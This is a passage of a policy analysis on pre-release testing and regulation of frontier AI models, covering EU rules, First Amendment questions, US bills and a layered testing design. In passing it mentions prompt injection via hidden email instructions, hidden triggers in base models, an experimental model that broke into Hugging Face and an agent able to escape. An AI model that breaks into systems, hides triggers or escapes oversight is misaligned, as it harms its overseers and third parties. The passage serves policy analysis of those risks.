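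Operators of critical infrastructure already have duties that a regulator could build on. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health to manage the risks from their suppliers. A national regulator could treat an untested model as one of those risks. The AI Act separately regulates "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in a power grid or water supply. The maker of such a system must check that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. These rules were delayed this year and will apply from December 2027.

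The EU is building some of the testing capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to finish a platform by the end of 2026 where energy, finance and health companies can try AI tools on mock networks. The research centre is also studying Chinese open models on its own secure computers, without asking the developers for special access or a licence. A Commission official said safety and security were not the study's main focus, so a bank couldn't rely on it as a safety clearance.

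Duties on infrastructure operators are well suited to the danger that a model is hostile by design, but they do nothing about attackers outside that infrastructure. They also let evaluators test the whole product, with the tools and permissions it will have.

### Private users

The last option is to make the user liable. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that the bill, which didn't pass, could have made it a crime to download DeepSeek.

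Running a model on a home computer leaves almost no trace for outsiders, so the police would find most offenders only while investigating something else. It makes more sense to punish what people do with the model. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it an offence to obtain a hacking tool intending to use it in an attack, and the law applies whether or not the model has been tested.

### Free speech and the licence to publish

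A law requiring American developers to pass a test before posting weights would make them get official permission to publish. When such a requirement applies to speech, American courts call it a prior restraint and rarely allow it. The closest cases concern encryption software, which the government used to treat as a weapon under its export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999, in an opinion it later withdrew, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government could have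 good reason to regulate what a program does.

The reply to the free-speech objection is that weights are much more like a tool than a text, because nobody can read them as they would source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it. The order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A rule of this kind must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

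Weights have some expressive use. Researchers study them to learn how models represent ideas, and publish them so that others can check their work. They probably deserve some protection as speech, but less than an essay or readable code. A testing law that covered only models with a measured dangerous ability would then have a reasonable chance in court.

Whether a testing law survived a First Amendment challenge would depend heavily on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film licensing systems to give the censor a short deadline and provide a prompt decision by a judge. A testing law with a public standard, a 30-day limit and quick court review would resemble such a system. The current American order uses a classified benchmark and sets no deadline for an answer, so its test would be very hard to defend if Congress made it compulsory.

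The government would also have to show that the restriction reduces the danger. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that limits on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people once other models are freely available. His argument is much weaker for a model that would be more dangerous than any already available.

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a foreign developer such as Moonshot probably could not bring the case itself, but Americans who want its model could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

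The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 mainly because the app let a foreign adversary collect data on about 170 million Americans. Weights on an American server send no data to China, so a law that kept Chinese models out of libraries would need another justification, such as evidence of hidden triggers or dangerous capabilities.

### A test before local use

No American law could have made Zhipu wait for a test before publishing GLM-5.2. At most, a law could have required American businesses and cloud hosts to wait for the result. Attackers could then have used the model during the three weeks CAISI needed to assess it, while companies that obeyed the law waited.

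A closed model, unlike one with downloadable weights, can still be recalled after launch if it does badly on a test. When Anthropic shut down two models in June, users in Europe lost access too, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported.

Testing before local use still has some value. It can prevent a hospital from installing a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email. Banks can also learn from the results which kinds of attack to expect, although a voluntary test could provide the same information. Developers that want foreign customers from the first day would have a reason to submit a model before publishing it. That incentive could be strong for Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, and weak for a laboratory that earns nothing from foreign users.

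The three-week wait could also force a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July, to defend itself without a model that its attacker can use freely. A sensible law would therefore exempt defensive security work, at least on isolated machines, and automatically allow general use if the testers missed their deadline.

Preventing a dangerous release is much more ambitious. For a foreign model, it requires someone with power over the developer before it uploads the weights. For a Chinese company with no business abroad, that means the Chinese government.

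### Reciprocal testing

Governments already accept each other's tests for many products. Under a 1998 agreement, the EU and the United States recognise each other's laboratories for some of these, such as telecommunications equipment, so manufacturers don't have to repeat every test. Under a similar agreement for AI, each government would test its own developers' models before release, using agreed methods, and share the results. Britain and the United States took a step towards this when they jointly assessed K3, though its developer was from neither country.

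Mutual recognition depends on trust. European and American regulators normally rely heavily on each other's work on new aircraft. But after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft resume flying in Europe. If a regulator can lose confidence in a close partner's tests, the US government is unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for K3 without checking it.

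Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, American evaluators can rerun the test and check whether the reported score was accurate. This would be too late to stop that release, but a false score would damage Beijing's credibility for the next one. China couldn't check closed American models in the same way. It would probably ask for access, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give a Chinese state laboratory a version of Mythos without safeguards.

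Sharing the tests is risky too. A hacking test may reveal unpatched flaws, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. A biology test can reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest. The two governments could begin with tasks that use simulated networks and known flaws, which reveal less.

At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). Neither side agreed to slow development, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls to do so as "fearmongering". The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, after which Trump spoke of "joint guardrails"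 without giving details. They have announced no agreement on testing.

As a modest first step, each government could tell the other before one of its developers published the weights of a model that scored above an agreed level on hacking tests, which would give banks and software companies some time to prepare. Each government would need to test its developers' models for hacking ability before release and have the power to delay them. Beijing's current rules mostly concern what public chatbots say, and Washington's framework is voluntary and does not cover open models.

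Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that other governments have proposed a wider forum. Finland and Norway want an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries and the EU support them. Virkkunen has also called for national safety organisations to work together more closely. The proposed body could publish common tests and compare results without the power to block a model. That might make it easier for China to join, but a developer could still publish a model's weights before anyone had tested them.

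## Proposals that combine triggers, applied to the same five models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the bills' chances, though President Trump could veto any of them.

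### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. Its trigger applies only when the compute, revenue and spending criteria are all met. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes those of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or started to | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
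| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Follow a published safety framework, assess each model's risks, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed private verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Only developers in the large tier have to assess their models. A frontier developer below that tier has to report any assessments it made under its safety framework, but it doesn't need to have a framework. Because the large tier's conditions are joined by "and", it also excludes a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing. The bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, was looser still. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft applied the $50 million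 condition to every frontier developer, so a company without sales would have had no duties.

The trigger's worst flaw is probably that the bill only lets the responsible official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, "increase" the compute threshold. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when updating the threshold, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. To keep covering models with the same ability, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law.

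The bill doesn't exempt open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, and releasing the weights of a previously closed model can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. The bill covers developers of any nationality "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company with American users.

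But the report may come out with the weights, and no licensed verifier has to examine a particular model before its release. A bad assessment doesn't by itself stop the release. If the verifier thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls this the "exclusive means" by which federal officials could restrict a frontier model on such grounds. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if officials sent it because of that kind of risk.

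The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The break-ins at South Korean financial firms would probably not have qualified.

The July bill partly avoids the problem of a baseline that moves with each release. It disregards dangerous information only if people can already get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. The clause on help with weapons is weaker because it counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a published Chinese model has already made the same assistance public.

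An emergency order also applies to versions that someone has fine-tuned, merged or compressed, and to models later trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This is an unusually broad rule on derivatives. However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights a month before the order isn't obviously any of these, so the government could have nobody to enforce the order against even though it applies to the model.

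Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, keeps the private verifiers and the power to block a model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

### MONITOR, SAFE and the Senate draft

The bills differ most in what happens before release. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system under which advanced models would need approval before release. Private organisations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law, though with a statute developers would at least know whom to apply to.

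SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

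Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 15 in 18 months, so any compute figure in the final text would be out of date by the time it took effect. SAFE also suits companies where evaluators can work on site. The US government can send staff to OpenAI in San Francisco, but it would need the Chinese government's permission to send them to Moonshot.

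Senate negotiators took a different approach in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and courts usually decide after the harm whether a company met it. Such a duty can apply to every developer without a threshold. But to use a power to block releases, someone has to know which models to examine before they are released.

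In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combines a lower compute threshold with a choice between two measures of the developer's size. It covers a model if

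*C* > 10<sup>25</sup> and (*R* > *r* or *S* > *s*)

where *C* is training compute, *R* the developer's revenue, *S* its research spending, and *r* and *s* the set amounts. For comparison, the large tier of the July FRONTIER bill is

*C* > 10<sup>26</sup> and *R* > $50 million and *S* ≥ $1 billion

where *S* is AI development spending. The "or" makes a considerable difference for open weights. A developer that gives its models away may have little revenue, but it can't train a leading model without spending a lot on research. Anthropic's version could therefore cover such a developer when the FRONTIER bill would not. That fits Amodei's call in July for testing capable open models as well as closed ones.

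OpenAI published its own blueprint in June and in September called for rules based on capability. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, appears to be a mark-up of that blueprint. It discusses a system in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release the model once a deadline has passed. The Institute points out that CAISI's capacity limits how well such a system can work. If CAISI has 30 days and enough staff to evaluate three models, and developers submit six, they can legally release the other three untested.

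| Proposal | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Yes; in the July text, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, since release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |
| Blueprint reviewed by the Institute | CAISI, with private assessors | No |

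### The objections

Most early criticism of the FRONTIER bill concerned state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made a similar objection to the July bill.

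The objection also matters for the trigger, because the July bill imposed federal duties only above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers of any size for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. A state couldn't have required outside audits of small models with dangerous hacking skills, and no federal rule would have covered those models either. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws.

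Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Developers count their own training compute, so an employee may be the only person who can tell the regulator that a run reported at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> was really 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Supporters and critics also disagree about private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July bill, favors licensed verifiers because Congress then doesn't have to write technical standards into law. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a similar plan, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Institute seems right for the next few years. Under the July bill, developers choose and hire their verifiers, as banks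 chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. The bill requires verifiers to prove their independence and lets the Under Secretary revoke their licences, which should help, but a verifier with five possible clients would still depend heavily on each of them.

The July bill largely avoids the more familiar complaint that compulsory testing burdens open-weight developers and protects large firms, because its expensive duties begin at $1 billion of spending. If anything, the bill favours open-weight developers, because a developer with little revenue stays in the bottom tier however much it spends. The bill's standard also weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, so a developer can count the benefits of free access.

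The complaint is stronger against licensing. A company with five products on sale can wait two months for approval of a sixth, but a start-up with one model may run out of money. Open-weight developers would also pay more, since their models cost more to test properly, and many of them have no subscription income to cover the expense. A government could remove much of the unfairness by paying for the tests and committing to a deadline. Closed developers would still have the advantage of being able to rely on their safeguards.

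### Five models under six rules

Applying the rules to particular models brings out differences that are hard to see in the definitions. The five cases are:

- a closed American frontier model, such as one of the Claude models of 2026
- Kimi K3
- Cursor's Composer 2, an American product built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5
- Mistral Large 4, a French model with a trillion parameters, whose weights Mistral released in late October
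- an invented American model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens that include a stronger model's answers, which is very good at hacking and free to download

The simple triggers are a Chinese developer, downloadable weights, more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute (including the base model's training), and a hacking score. A model meets the hypothetical hacking trigger if it completes the 32-step simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. The FRONTIER column uses the July text's large tier, where the duty to assess a model begins.

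| Model | Chinese developer | Open weights | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Hacking score | FRONTIER, July text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | Missed | Missed | Probably covered | Covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Kimi K3 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Probably missed | Unclear |
| Composer 2 | Unclear | Missed | Probably covered | Unclear | Missed | Probably covered |
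| Mistral Large 4 | Missed | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Probably missed | Unclear |
| Small distilled model | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |

("Missed" here means only that the rule wouldn't select the model. Mistral Large 4 may be harmless.)

The July bill on frontier models may not cover the best American ones. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, which puts them outside the bill, although Anthropic itself is easily large enough to be covered. The duties to assess risks and publish a report, and the power to issue an emergency order, apply only to "frontier models", so they would cover only Claude models above the threshold. The bill's other duties would apply to Anthropic as a company if it had trained even one such model.

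Kimi K3 probably escapes too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion, that is about 86 billion. Training on 30 trillion tokens, as K2.5 did, would then take

6 × (8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

which is above the European threshold but less than a sixth of the American one. Both assumptions could be wrong, and reinforcement learning adds to the total. Still, Moonshot would have needed nearly 200 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> at that size. So the model that alarmed Washington in July was probably beyond the reach of a bill that Congress received the same month, including its emergency powers.

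K3 would probably meet Anthropic's lower compute threshold. It is less certain whether Moonshot, a private company, is big enough to meet one of the financial tests.

K3's "covered" for hacking is also less secure than it looks, because it completed the attack only once. If its true success rate was one in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

The same test, if repeated, would let K3 through about a third of the time. The best closed models completed the attack six or seven times, so luck would hardly have affected their result. A rule based on the average number of steps would give steadier results than one based on a single success.

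Composer 2 is Chinese if the law goes by the base model and American if it goes by the developer. The open-weight trigger misses it because Cursor keeps its weights private, even though anyone can download the base model, K2.5. The compute trigger catches it even if the law ignores the base model, because Cursor's own share of the compute was about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, would almost certainly meet any reasonable threshold for company size. Testing K2.5 alone isn't enough to fill in the hacking cell, because Cursor trained the model further in programming, a skill that carries over to hacking.

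If Mistral Large 4 uses 3% of its parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just over half the European threshold. At 6%, it would exceed the threshold. A trigger for Chinese developers would not cover the model. A trigger for all foreign developers would cover it in the United States but not in France, which is one reason allies would find it difficult to share a rule based on origin.

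Neither proposal covers the small distilled model. Its training took 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a fortieth of Anthropic's threshold and less than a four-hundredth of the FRONTIER bill's. Only two crude triggers would select it, one for open weights and one for hacking ability. The open-weight trigger would also select every other model on Hugging Face, so in practice nobody would get round to testing this one. The hacking trigger works only if someone runs the attack on this model, and no other rule would have drawn attention to it.

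One provision of the FRONTIER bill might cover the new model. If the Secretary had already issued an emergency order against the stronger model, the order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the stronger model's answers. But it would bind the new model's developer only if that developer had acted in concert with the original developer, and a start-up that copied a competitor through ordinary accounts would not have done so.

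### A layered design

The table suggests using each trigger for the job it does best, in roughly the order in which the facts become known.

Compute and developer size can provide early warning. A developer would notify the regulator before the end of training if the run was going to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, counting the base model, or if the developer had spent more than a set amount on AI in the past three years. The notice would name the base model and state whether the developer planned to publish the weights. The spending threshold would cover efficient models from rich laboratories, such as the Claude models that took less compute than legislators expected, and the compute threshold is needed for big projects by companies that have only just raised their money. The regulator would need the power to lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

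This stage will cover many harmless models, since a company such as Alibaba would have to report even its small ones. Developers should therefore have to submit only a short form and the results of a cheap screen. They would run the screen, and the regulator would repeat some of it. The screen should include short hacking and biology tests alongside general benchmarks, because a model that specializes in one of these areas can be mediocre at everything else. Developers could immediately release models that score well below the danger level, but open-weight models would need a wider margin.

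The rest would get a full test, and whether they passed could depend on how they were released. Suppose the law allows a model to give an unskilled attacker at most a 10% chance of breaking into a small company. Without safeguards, one model gives the attacker a 40% chance. The developer's filters and account bans reduce that to 4%, even allowing for repeated attempts and jailbreaks. Under the same limit, the model would pass if offered as a service but fail if released for download, because users could then run it without those safeguards.

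Origin would be considered last, and only for some users. A product built on a Chinese base model would need a search for hidden triggers and political bias before a government agency, power company or bank used it. The model's origin would not change the hacking test or the pass mark. A French ministry could use the same rule to order a search of an American model, so the rule would be easier to defend as a security measure than one written for a single country.

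Under this design, the closed American model would be covered because of its developer's size, and evaluators would run the full test with its safeguards on. Moonshot would need one approval to offer K3 as a service and another to release its weights, and banks that wanted to use K3 would also have to wait for the search for hidden triggers. For Composer 2, evaluators could start from existing results for K2.5, test what Cursor's training had added, and look for hidden triggers that had survived that training. Mistral would submit a form and its screening results, and if the scores were low, it could publish Large 4 the same week.

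Missing the testing deadline should have different consequences for open and closed models. If the testers ran out of time, a closed model could go on sale, because the developer could withdraw it after a bad result. An open model can't be withdrawn, so the testers should be able to extend the deadline once, with a judge's approval. The government could still delay open models by underfunding its testers. A fixed maximum, perhaps 60 days in total, would limit the delay, but some open models would be released before testing was complete.

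### Where the design still fails

The first stage misses the small distilled model, as do the two proposals. A regulator could also require developers to notify it when they train a model of any size mainly on hacking or biology data, or advertise it for such work. CAISI could also run the short tests on the most popular new downloads each week. The notification rule depends on the developer's honesty, and the weekly tests would find the model only after publication. An extremely low compute threshold would catch it in time, but thousands of students and hobbyists would also have to file forms, and the regulator would soon stop reading them.

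Each added stage is also another chance to lose a dangerous model. If the early filter, the screen and the full test each catch 90% of the dangerous models that reach them, together they catch

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

or about seven in ten. Side entrances that recovered half of what the filter missed would raise the total to 77%. Improving the full test can't help with a model that never reaches it, so money spent on better hacking tests may do less good than money spent on a wider search for models to test.

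The design also gives an American regulator no power over Moonshot before it publishes a model. For foreign open-weight models, it mostly determines what local companies and agencies may use. The separate approvals for K3 depend on the Chinese government wanting them too.

Lastly, these stages all lead up to release, and a model can do harm before then. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still experimental, so a test before release would have come too late. The July FRONTIER bill requires large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, which is too slow for an agent that can escape in an afternoon. SAFE's requirement to test a model before the company uses it internally is better. But the test would have to happen in the middle of development, when the model is changing from week to week and the results may be out of date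 before the evaluators have written them up.
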